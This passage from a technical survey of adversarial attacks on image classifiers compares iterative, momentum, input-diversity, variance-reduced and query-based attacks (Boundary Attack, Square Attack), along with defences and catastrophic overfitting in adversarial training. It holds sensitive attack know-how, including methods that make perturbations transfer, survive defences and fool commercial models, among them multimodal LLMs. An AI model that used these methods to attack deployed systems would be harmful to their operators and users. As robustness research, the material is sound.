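DI2-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image while computing the perturbation, which is almost what Xie and colleagues' defence does to remove it. But JPEG and quilting with total variation failed as badly as that defence, although the attack uses neither. An iterative perturbation therefore seems fragile when it is tuned to one exact version of the image, but much less so when the attack also uses other versions. Pixel deflection and super-resolution still recovered more than half of the DI2-FGSM images. No defence raised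 accuracy above 31.7% against MDI2-FGSM.

### Removing the perturbation or changing the scale

Mustafa and colleagues also tested the two parts of their defence separately. Wavelet denoising alone raised accuracy on I-FGSM images from 11.4% to 76.4%, but on FGSM images at $\varepsilon = 10$ only from 30.5% to 32.7%. Super-resolution alone raised accuracy to 95.9% and 73.3% respectively, so it accounted for most of the defence's improvement.

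They attribute super-resolution's success to the high-frequency detail added by the network, which they say moves the image back towards the range of natural photographs. To test this, they trained a detector that distinguished clean images from attacked ones with 99.6% accuracy, and it classified about 91% of the super-resolved images as clean. This evidence is weak because enlarging an image could change the detector's output without making the image more natural.

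Tests of ordinary enlargement suggest that most of super-resolution's recovery from I-FGSM comes from the change of scale, while its trained network contributes more against FGSM than against I-FGSM. The tests used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition and doubled their width and height by repeating each pixel, which adds no detail and removes none of the perturbation. This raised accuracy on I-FGSM images from 10.1% to 86.4%, close to the 89.7% achieved with super-resolution. For FGSM at $\varepsilon = 10$, enlargement raised accuracy from 23.1% to 52.9%, while super-resolution raised it to 69.8%.

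Doubling the size of I-FGSM images with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, gave the classifier an accuracy of 83.4%. Shrinking the enlarged images back to their original size reduced this to 41.9%, even though accuracy on clean images fell only from 94.3% to 91.1%. Enlarging images beyond double their width makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. With super-resolution, its accuracy on them was 97.2% at twice the original width, 79.0% at three times and 59.2% at four times.

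### A shift of one pixel

Xie and colleagues had already tested how small a change of position or scale is enough to undo an attack. They enlarged 500 images to 330 × 330 and padded them to 331 × 331, which leaves only four possible positions. They required each attack to fool the network in three positions, then tested it in the fourth. In a separate experiment, they computed the attack at 330 × 330 and tested the image after resizing it to 331 × 331. The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3.

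| Attack | Three attacked positions | Fourth position | Attacked size | One pixel larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 36.4% | 39.6% | 30.8% | 56.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 33.5% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 48.8% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 34.5% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepFool | 0.9% | 97.2% | 2.6% | 99.4% |
| CW | 0.8% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 97.8% |

Moving the image by one pixel does not change the values of the picture or the perturbation. It had almost no effect on FGSM attacks but undid nearly all the DeepFool attacks. Resizing the image by one pixel worked better against every attack, perhaps because it slightly blends neighbouring pixels.

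These results are weaker evidence about repeated steps than they seem, because DeepFool and CW also aim to stop just past the boundary, where almost any disturbance may push the image back. Xie and colleagues found that small random changes in hue restored 95.0% of DeepFool images and 72.1% of CW images on Inception v3. Random changes in brightness of up to 32 levels restored 79.4% and 34.5%. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changing the brightness undid less than 5% of BIM attacks. I-FGSM keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so comparing it with FGSM is a better test of whether repeated steps make a perturbation fragile.

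### When the attacker expects random resizing

In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues used 5,000 images that all their networks labelled correctly when clean. They tested three attackers. The first did not know about the resizing and padding. The second knew about them and computed the attack for one arrangement, with the image at its original size in the centre of the frame. The third and strongest used 21 arrangements at once, with five sizes and up to five positions for each. The researchers tested this attack on only 500 images because it required so much computation. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 with random resizing and padding.

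| Attack | Attacker unaware | One arrangement | 21 arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 54.5% | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| CW | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Preparing for one arrangement hardly helped the attacker. When the attack was computed on 21 arrangements, FGSM at $\varepsilon = 10$ was almost as effective against the defence as against those 21, on which accuracy was 30.4%. CW images also became much harder to recover, which again suggests that an iterative perturbation survives better if it is computed on several versions of the image. These are not worst-case figures, because the attacker tried only 21 of the 12,528 possible arrangements.

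When the attacker is unaware of the defence, the FGSM result at $\varepsilon = 10$ is close to the 53.2% that Mustafa and colleagues later measured for the same defence and classifier. The DeepFool and CW results are 7 to 9 points higher than theirs. The test images differed, and the attack settings may have differed too, so the exact recovery rates for these attacks are somewhat uncertain.

### Adding a network trained on one-step examples

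Resizing and padding did worst against FGSM, so Xie and colleagues combined them with a network trained to resist it, Inception-ResNet v2 after ensemble adversarial training. This training includes one-step adversarial examples computed on the network itself and on other networks. The table shows the combined defence's accuracy against attackers who did not know about the random layers.

| Attack | Trained network alone | With resizing and padding |
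|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 84.4% | 95.7% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 87.4% | 94.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CW | 0.9% | 98.8% |

With both defences, the network did well against all five attacks. Even against the attacker with 21 arrangements, its accuracy was between 86.1% and 93.5%. Xie and colleagues entered a version of this network in a 2017 competition, where it faced 156 attacks. They report that it scored 0.924 and placed second among 107 teams, while the adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

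Training may still have helped the network against iterative attacks, despite the near-zero figures for the trained network alone. DeepFool and CW have no fixed budget, so they fool almost any network. To judge the training fairly, we would need to know whether they needed larger perturbations after it, but Xie and colleagues did not report the sizes. Oddly, the network's accuracy rose with the FGSM budget. It may have learned to recognise FGSM's pattern, which is easier to see in a larger perturbation.

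### Why training on one-step examples can collapse

Tests that give FGSM and BIM the same budget avoid this problem. In *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019) trained one network on clean and FGSM images of handwritten digits and another on clean and BIM images. The FGSM-trained network labelled 98.65% of FGSM images correctly but only 2.16% of 10-step BIM images. The BIM-trained network scored 96.74% on FGSM images and 93.29% on BIM images, but each round of training took more than three times as long. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the FGSM-trained network scored 90.05% on FGSM images and 6.68% on BIM images.

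A network can reduce its loss on FGSM examples without becoming robust. Suppose that the loss along FGSM's path is

$$J(s) = 4s(1 - s),$$

where $s$ runs from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the full budget. The gradient at the start points along the path, so FGSM goes all the way to $s = 1$, where the loss is back to zero. An iterative attack with steps of 0.25 stops at $s = 0.5$, where the loss is 1. Training sees only the clean image and the FGSM image, and both have zero loss, so nothing corrects the peak between them.

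Researchers call a sudden failure of this kind catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), robustness to multi-step attacks can drop to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while robustness to FGSM quickly rises. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that shortly before the collapse, the attack begins to lower the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. Penalising these examples during training prevented the collapse in its experiments.

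Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely. In FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$, accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Checkpoints from a repeat run, saved every 100 batches of training images, showed the following changes between the last healthy checkpoint and the next one:

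- Accuracy against 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.
- Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%.
- The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so the two attacks no longer had anything in common.

At that point, FGSM no longer finds harmful perturbations, so the network effectively trains on clean images. Testing with a short iterative attack can also fail to reveal the problem. Accuracy against 3-step PGD rose to 86% while 10-step PGD was breaking the network.

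Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, and the averaged network stayed 44% to 46% accurate against 10-step PGD throughout the event. Moving gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

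The proposed remedy resets the weights to their average when accuracy against PGD on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. It does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well. Pan applied it to a modified one-step method that had collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. None of the four runs with the remedy collapsed, but Pan acknowledges that four runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53%.

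Other researchers explain the collapse differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern instead of the image's content. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes it to gradients concentrated on a few pixels, and prevents it by adapting the shape of the FGSM step to how concentrated the gradients are. These explanations may be compatible with Pan's, which mainly concerns why the training loss fails to correct the problem.

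One-step training can still work with precautions, such as starting FGSM from a random point. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods on the same networks. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step method reached 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack after 49 minutes of training, while PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% after 117 minutes. Random starts alone were less reliable, averaging 43.1% with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs.

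Plain FGSM training scored 37.3%, but the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out images, so the score would not show a collapse to zero later in training.

The risk also depends on how much of the network is trained. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) fine-tuned only a small part of an existing network on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs. FGSM training remained stable at budgets below 24 when it updated only the network's bias terms, and below 16 when it updated only small added modules. A network trained from scratch on the same photographs collapsed at a budget of 8.

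## Momentum and varied inputs: iterative attacks that are hard to undo

In the 2019 comparison of defences, random resizing and padding restored most of the images attacked with I-FGSM but very few of those attacked with DI2-FGSM. Both attacks refine the perturbation over many steps, so the difference seems to depend more on the gradients those steps follow than on repetition alone. Attacks that average or vary the gradients produce perturbations that also work on other networks and on altered images.

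### Overfitting to the attacked network

A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples and so does worse on new ones. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to attacks, treating the perturbation as the model and the attacked network as the training data. FGSM underfits because its single gradient is inaccurate far from the original image. I-FGSM overfits because it follows increases in the attacked network's loss, even into small regions of wrong labels that other networks don't share. The pixel interactions that build up over repeated steps may contribute to this overfitting.

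Transferring an adversarial image to another network therefore tests whether it has overfitted to the source network, and so does slightly changing the image. *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator* (Xiang, Su and colleagues, 2021) points out that a rotation or change of scale can be treated as part of the target model, so a network that receives rotated images is, for the attacker, a different network.

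Dong and colleagues attacked four ordinary ImageNet networks with $\varepsilon = 16$ and tested each perturbation on the other three. All four networks labelled the 1,000 clean images correctly. The table shows the percentage of images mislabelled after attacks on Inception v3, with 10 steps for the iterative attacks.

| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
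|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

I-FGSM transferred less well than FGSM in 10 of the 12 pairs of networks, and averaged 24.2% success on unseen networks, compared with 28.6% for FGSM. When Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on unseen networks fell gradually. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) found a similar decline for several iterative attacks over 1 to 20 steps. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that I-FGSM usually transfers better with fewer steps.

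### More steps can mean a smaller perturbation

These experiments fix the budget but not the L2 size. Dong and colleagues' algorithm divides the budget equally among the $T$ steps, so $\alpha = \varepsilon/T$, and a value reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. If the sign of each step were random, as in the earlier estimate for BIM, the typical change would be $\varepsilon/\sqrt{T}$, or 5.1 levels after 10 steps at $\varepsilon = 16$, compared with 16 for FGSM. Real gradients are more consistent, but I-FGSM may still have transferred less well partly because its perturbations were smaller.

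Larger steps gave a different result. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used five steps of 5 with a budget of 15, so without clipping a value could move well past the limit. If a coin toss decided the sign of each step, the typical change would be 9.6 levels out of 15. The iterative attack transferred better than FGSM in 22 of 30 pairs of ImageNet networks. In the other eight pairs, the examples were made on VGG networks and tested on ResNets or DenseNets, so similarity between the networks matters too.

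They also tested two of these pairs with 100 steps of size 1 at the same budget. The success rate rose from 58.7% to 62.2% for attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, and from 15.9% to 24.1% in the other direction. The two experiments used different random images, so the exact gains are uncertain, but using twenty times as many steps did not visibly reduce success.

Repeated steps also helped when Dong and colleagues attacked three networks at once, by averaging their raw scores, and tested the resulting images on a fourth. I-FGSM fooled the fourth network on 43.5% to 72.1% of images, depending on which network they held out, compared with 35.9% to 45.7% for FGSM, and it did better in all four cases. Exploiting a detail that affects only one network helps less when attacking several, so further steps are more likely to exploit weaknesses that the networks share.

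Xiang and colleagues' results show the same reversal when the unseen network has a JPEG defence. When the attacks were computed on one network, PGD succeeded on 26.7% of images and FGSM on 37.6%. With three source networks, PGD succeeded on 58.0% and FGSM on 49.1%.

### Momentum

MI-FGSM, the attack that Dong and colleagues proposed, moves each value according to a running total of past gradients:

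$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values prevents steps with large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. With $\mu = 0$, the attack is I-FGSM. The attack transferred best with $\mu = 1$, which weights all past gradients equally.

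Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over four steps are 3, −1, 2 and −1. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With $\mu = 1$, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so MI-FGSM moves it up four times. Momentum keeps the attack from following brief reversals that may reflect the network's local irregularities. It also makes the perturbation larger.

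In the table above, MI-FGSM transferred about twice as well as I-FGSM with the same number of steps, the same budget and one gradient per step. Its success on unseen networks also stayed high as the number of steps grew. Dong and colleagues found that momentum made the step directions more stable, which they think helps the attack escape regions peculiar to one network. They also acknowledge that the perturbation's larger L2 size may help. Their experiments with an L2 budget don't separate the two explanations, because the budget limits the total length of the steps, and a winding path still ends closer to the original image than a straight path of the same length.

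### Random resizing during the attack

DI2-FGSM, short for diverse inputs iterative FGSM, changes the image on which it computes the gradient. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, took the idea from data augmentation, in which engineers reduce overfitting by training a network on altered copies of its images. The update is

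$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_n + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, T(x_n; p), y)\big)\Big\}.$$

At each step, with probability $p$, the function $T$ enlarges the 299 × 299 image to a random size below 330 × 330 and pads it with zeros at a random position. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The attack still needs only one gradient per step. Backpropagation passes through the resizing, so the perturbation keeps the original dimensions.

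Xie and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 15$, steps of 1 and $p = 0.5$. When examples made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, success rates were 14.8% for I-FGSM, 23.5% for FGSM, 35.5% for DI2-FGSM, which uses random resizing alone, and 63.9% for a version with both random resizing and momentum. But on a version of Inception v3 trained on one-step examples from several networks, DI2-FGSM succeeded less often than FGSM, on 5.5% of images compared with 8.0%.

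The attack also weakened defences that work differently from random resizing. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on eight networks at once, in 10 steps with budgets from 4 to 16, and tested them on the three best defences from the 2017 competition. The table shows the success rates.

| Attack | Denoising network | Random resizing and padding | JPEG, rotation, shifting and zooming |
|---|---|---|---|
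| I-FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% |
| DI2-FGSM | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Both combined | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% |

Xie and colleagues tested how the number of steps affects DI2-FGSM by attacking six networks at once and holding out a seventh. As they raised the number of steps from 15 to 31, the success rate kept rising on both the attacked and the held-out networks. With momentum, it also rose, except on held-out networks that had adversarial training.

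In this experiment, the budget stayed at 15 regardless of the number of steps, and each step had size 1. The L2 size may still have grown with more steps. With 15 steps, a value reaches the limit only if it never reverses, while with 31 steps it can reach the limit even if eight steps go in the wrong direction.

A second experiment avoids this problem by shrinking the steps as their number rises, so that they always add up to the budget. As the steps became smaller and more numerous, DI2-FGSM's success on unseen networks hardly changed, and with momentum it improved. In Dong and colleagues' test, I-FGSM transferred less well as steps were added under the same rule. That test attacked a single network, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is good evidence that extra steps need not make a perturbation more specific to the attacked network.

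### Averaging over noisy copies

Wu and colleagues blame poor transfer on small, irregular fluctuations in the loss of each network. Their variance-reduced attack smooths these out by averaging the gradient over $m$ copies of the current image with different Gaussian noise:

$$G_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(x_t + \xi_i, y), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The attack then takes a sign step along $G_t$. In most ImageNet tests, $m$ was 20 and $\sigma$ was 15 levels, the same as the budget.

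A simple calculation shows why averaging might help. Suppose the gradients of two networks have a part in common and each also has a private part, unrelated to the other and equally long. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, is then 0.5. If the private part of the first network varies independently from one noisy copy to the next, averaging over $m$ copies raises the similarity to

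$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1 + 1/m)}},$$

which is 0.69 for $m = 20$. It can't exceed 0.71, because the second network's gradient still contains its own private part. Wu and colleagues measured the similarity for two pairs of ImageNet networks and found that it did rise with $m$.

To make the comparison fair, they gave the ordinary and variance-reduced attacks each 100 gradients per image. The ordinary attack took 100 steps of size 1, and the variance-reduced attack took five steps of size 5 with 20 noisy copies per step. The table shows success rates at $\varepsilon = 15$ for four of the 20 pairs they tested.

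| Attacked network → unseen network | 100 ordinary steps | 5 averaged steps |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-152 | 50.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-34 → DenseNet-121 | 51.5% | 76.4% |
| VGG-13 → DenseNet-121 | 24.1% | 49.2% |
| VGG-13 → VGG-19 | 90.6% | 96.4% |

Averaging raised the success rate in all 20 pairs, by 4 to 33 percentage points. It also combined well with momentum. From ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, the success rate was 65.6% with momentum alone, 73.1% with averaging alone and 86.5% with both, although momentum alone used far fewer gradients.

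The one-step version gives the clearest evidence that the pattern matters. Like FGSM, it moves almost every value by the full budget, so the two perturbations have the same L∞ size and almost exactly the same L2 size, and differ only in their signs. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 10$, averaging over 100 noisy copies raised the success rate of attacks built on ResNet-20 and tested on DenseNet from 71.6% to 90.0%. In the other direction, the rate rose from 72.0% to 90.5%. Averaging made almost no difference when the attacked network was LeNet, a much less accurate classifier, perhaps because LeNet has little in common with the others even after smoothing.

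### Rotation, noise, blur and JPEG

Wu and colleagues then tested whether averaging also protects a perturbation from changes to the image. They computed attacks on DenseNet-121 with $\varepsilon = 15$, applied rotation, Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression, and measured destruction rates with ResNet-34 as the target. The variance-reduced perturbations were much harder to undo than the ordinary ones. They plotted the rates as curves without giving the numbers, so the size of the gap is known only roughly.

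The attack was designed to withstand only noise, so its resistance to rotation, blur and JPEG suggests that its perturbations are generally harder to disrupt. Some of the advantage could still come from a larger L2 size, since averaged gradients probably reverse direction less often and the steps cancel less. The choice of images is unlikely to explain the advantage. The stronger attack should also have fooled the network on images with more secure labels, and those labels are easier to recover, which would reduce the advantage.

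Xiang and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with $\varepsilon = 16$ and rotated the images before classification. The success rates below include only images whose clean version the network still recognised after the same rotation. The three iterative attacks each took 10 steps. DIM uses the random resizing and padding of DI2-FGSM.

| Attack | No rotation | 15° either way | 30° either way |
|---|---|---|---|
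| FGSM | 79.9% | 70.0–71.3% | 71.3–72.6% |
| PGD | 100% | 73.1–75.2% | 56.8–60.0% |
| Momentum | 100% | 91.1–92.4% | 83.1–84.2% |
| DIM | 100% | 97.3–97.7% | 94.6–94.9% |

A rotation of 30° undid at least 40% of the PGD attacks but only about 5% of the DIM attacks. Larger changes of scale undid more of the DIM attacks. When Xiang and colleagues rotated and shifted the images and also halved their size, DIM succeeded on 70.7% of them, slightly less than FGSM's 72.0%. DIM had used only slight enlargements when generating the attacks.

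The result for momentum is hard to reconcile with the 2019 comparison of defences, in which resizing and padding undid MI-FGSM about as easily as I-FGSM. The transformations differed, and the step settings may have differed too, but the 2019 study did not publish its settings. A perturbation that transfers better or resists rotation therefore won't necessarily survive every defence.

Xiang and colleagues also built an attack that smooths the gradient to imitate averaging over small shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Its one-step version again produces perturbations the same size as FGSM's. It fooled the network on 63.2% of unrotated images, compared with 79.9% for FGSM. After a 30° rotation, it fooled the network on 79.9% to 83.0% of images, compared with 71.3% to 72.6% for FGSM. Perturbations of equal size can therefore differ in how well they survive rotation, depending on their pattern.

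They also printed and photographed 1,000 attacked images. Inception v3 labelled 11.8% of the DIM images correctly when the camera faced the page directly, and 15.3% at an angle of 15° and a smaller scale. In Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 experiment, the same type of classifier had labelled 49% of randomly chosen BIM images correctly at the same budget. The printers, cameras and pictures differed, and without accuracy figures for clean photographs, we can't rule out that the photography caused some of the errors. Still, the large difference suggests that iterative attacks can survive printing even when they aren't designed for it.

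### Recent comparisons at equal budgets

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks in a common framework because earlier papers had often compared them unfairly. The untargeted attacks had a budget of 16 and took 10 steps of 1.6, with ResNet-50 as the attacked network. The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, where I-FGSM succeeded on 99.6% of images, and this hides much of its weakness elsewhere. Leaving ResNet-50 out, the average success rates over the other seven networks and five defences are

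- 28.7% for FGSM,
- 21.7% for I-FGSM,
- 33.1% for MI-FGSM,
- 48.8% for VMI-FGSM, which combines momentum with averaging over nearby images.

These results confirm the 2017 ranking on newer networks, including vision transformers. However, I-FGSM's steps again add up to exactly the budget, so its perturbations may be smaller than FGSM's. VMI-FGSM also uses more gradients per step than the others. Many newer studies use smaller budgets, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes a shift from budgets of 16 to 8 and even 4, because 16 has become fairly easy for strong attacks.

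In *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Liu and Wang (2025) average the gradient over copies of the image, each with the perturbation shifted by a few pixels. Using every possible shift would take too many gradients, so their attack picks several at random for each step. This improved the transfer of several kinds of attack, including MI-FGSM, but it too uses extra gradients.

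Liu and Wang chose shifts because ordinary perturbations often stop working when moved a few pixels relative to the picture. They shift a perturbation by up to $k$ pixels in each direction and define its local invariance as the share of these shifts after which it still fools the attacked network. For $k = 5$ there are 121 positions, including the original. Attacks with higher local invariance generally transferred better, which supports the idea that overfitting to a network is related to sensitivity to small changes in the image.

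Random resizing had a similar benefit in face recognition. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) measured how much the apparent effect of a 50-step attack depends on the evaluation procedure. Changing the procedure shifted the cosine similarity between faces by 0.034 to 0.047 for MI-FGSM, depending on the budget, but by no more than 0.011 for the attack with random resizing.

The best number of steps depends on the attack. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that VMI-FGSM kept improving with more steps. It also notes that later papers use 10 steps by default because the original momentum paper did. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) reports results for an attack that combined momentum, random resizing and averaging over shifts. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised its success on undefended networks by 6.9%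 on average, but on networks with adversarial training, success first rose and then fell as steps were added.

In some settings, momentum only delays overfitting. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that, on models that process sound and video together, MI-FGSM too eventually transferred less well as the number of steps grew. By contrast, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported a targeted attack on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 whose success rate rose from 29.0% at 50 steps to 60.0% at 300, though another 200 steps added only 2.3 points.

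## Attacks by query: perturbations found without gradients

Momentum and random resizing help a perturbation fool networks that the attacker can't inspect, but computing the perturbation still requires the gradients of some other network. The attacker can instead send altered images, called queries, to the target model and learn from its outputs. In a score-based attack the model returns a score for every label, and in a decision-based attack it returns only the predicted label.

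### What one query reveals

For an Inception v3 image, backpropagation computes the slope of the loss in all 268,203 pixel values in a single pass. A query returns the loss at one point. Two queries give the approximate slope in one direction $u$:

$$\frac{\ell(x + \beta u) - \ell(x)}{\beta} \approx u^\top \nabla \ell(x).$$

Measuring every entry of the gradient this way takes 268,204 queries, and the attacker must repeat them after each step. A method that needs fewer queries measures the slope along $B$ random directions and averages the directions, weighted by slope. With $n$ pixel values, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is about $\sqrt{B/(B+n)}$, or only 0.06 for 1,000 directions and 0.19 for 10,000. BIM computes the exact gradient in one pass.

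A single label gives the attacker even less information. Most small changes don't alter the label, so the attacker can't tell whether they brought the image closer to the boundary. Many query-based attacks therefore try random changes and keep the ones that help, instead of estimating a gradient.

### The Boundary Attack: starting from a wrong label

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), needs only labels. It begins with a heavily changed image that the model already gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting image is random noise. The attack then repeats three steps:

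1. Move the image in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original the same.
2. If the label is still wrong, move a little towards the original.
3. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise return to the previous one.

The attack adjusts the lengths of both moves as it runs. Next to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should leave the image with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary bends too much over that distance, and the attack shortens the moves. It also shortens the moves towards the original as the image gets closer, and the search has converged when their length approaches zero.

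Brendel and colleagues compared the results with those of three gradient-based attacks, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. They tuned FGSM's perturbation budget for each image. The table shows their scores converted to the root-mean-square change per pixel value for the median image, in levels from 0 to 255. The conversion assumes that the scores use a 0-to-1 scale, which is consistent with Carlini and Wagner's earlier results for CW.

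| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DeepFool | 17 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| CW | 12 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.070 |
| Boundary Attack | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.081 | 0.065 |

The Boundary Attack uses no gradients, but its perturbations were 1.9 to 3.9 times smaller than FGSM's and within about 25% of DeepFool's. They were also smaller than CW's in every test except on MNIST. However, CW ran with its default settings, which probably didn't suit the networks, since its perturbations on ImageNet were larger than DeepFool's, the reverse of Carlini and Wagner's own result.

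The Boundary Attack needed far more queries than the gradient-based attacks. On ResNet-50, it averaged 1.2 million forward passes per image, compared with 7 forward and 37 backward passes for DeepFool and 16,000 of each for CW. Most of the Boundary Attack's queries only refined a perturbation that was already hard to see.

Labels are also harder for a defender to hide than gradients. Defensive distillation trains a network so that its probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. FGSM failed on distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack still worked. Its typical perturbation was 8% larger than for ordinary networks on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar, which is true only of the MNIST result.

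They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name that each model returned. A few perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, but most had a typical change of roughly 8 to 25 levels and were sometimes slightly noticeable as noise.

### Square Attack: random patches at the full budget

By contrast, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the whole L∞ budget from the first query. It searches only for a better arrangement of positive and negative changes, not for a smaller perturbation.

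The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly raised or lowered by $\varepsilon$ in every colour channel. Then it picks a square at a random position and, for each channel, sets the perturbation across the whole square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. It keeps the square only if this reduces the gap between the correct label's score and that of the highest-scoring other label. On a 299 × 299 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares shrink from about 67 pixels across to about 4. The attack stops as soon as the model mislabels the image.

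Square patches work well against convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small square filters at every position. A patch changes a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. A 3 × 3 filter fits inside a 6 × 6 patch in 16 positions, inside a 4 × 9 patch of the same area in 14, and inside a 2 × 18 patch in none.

Experiments on ResNet-50 support this reasoning. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per colour in each square reduced it to 73. Using rectangles instead of squares took 93. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average only to 91 but more than doubled the median, from 11 to 26.

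The next table shows how much harder the search becomes with a smaller budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and allowed 10,000 queries per image. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Network | Budget (levels) | Failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 12.75 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 4 | 0.5% | 424 | 115 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.75 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
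| ResNet-50 | 4 | 0.3% | 652 | 213 |
| Inception v3 | 12.75 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| Inception v3 | 4 | 5.4% | 1,013 | 391 |

At the larger budget, the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. Cutting the budget to less than a third multiplied the mean number of queries by 5 to 14.

Finding the smallest possible perturbation takes far more queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used about 1,800 times as many queries as Square Attack at $\varepsilon = 4$, and its typical change per value was about 50 times smaller. The comparison is rough because only Square Attack uses the model's scores. Later decision-based attacks need fewer queries. *HopSkipJump* estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of nearby points, and *ADBA* (2024) uses an approximate distance to the boundary to decide which of two directions is better. *ADBA* reports high success rates with few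 queries on six ImageNet networks.

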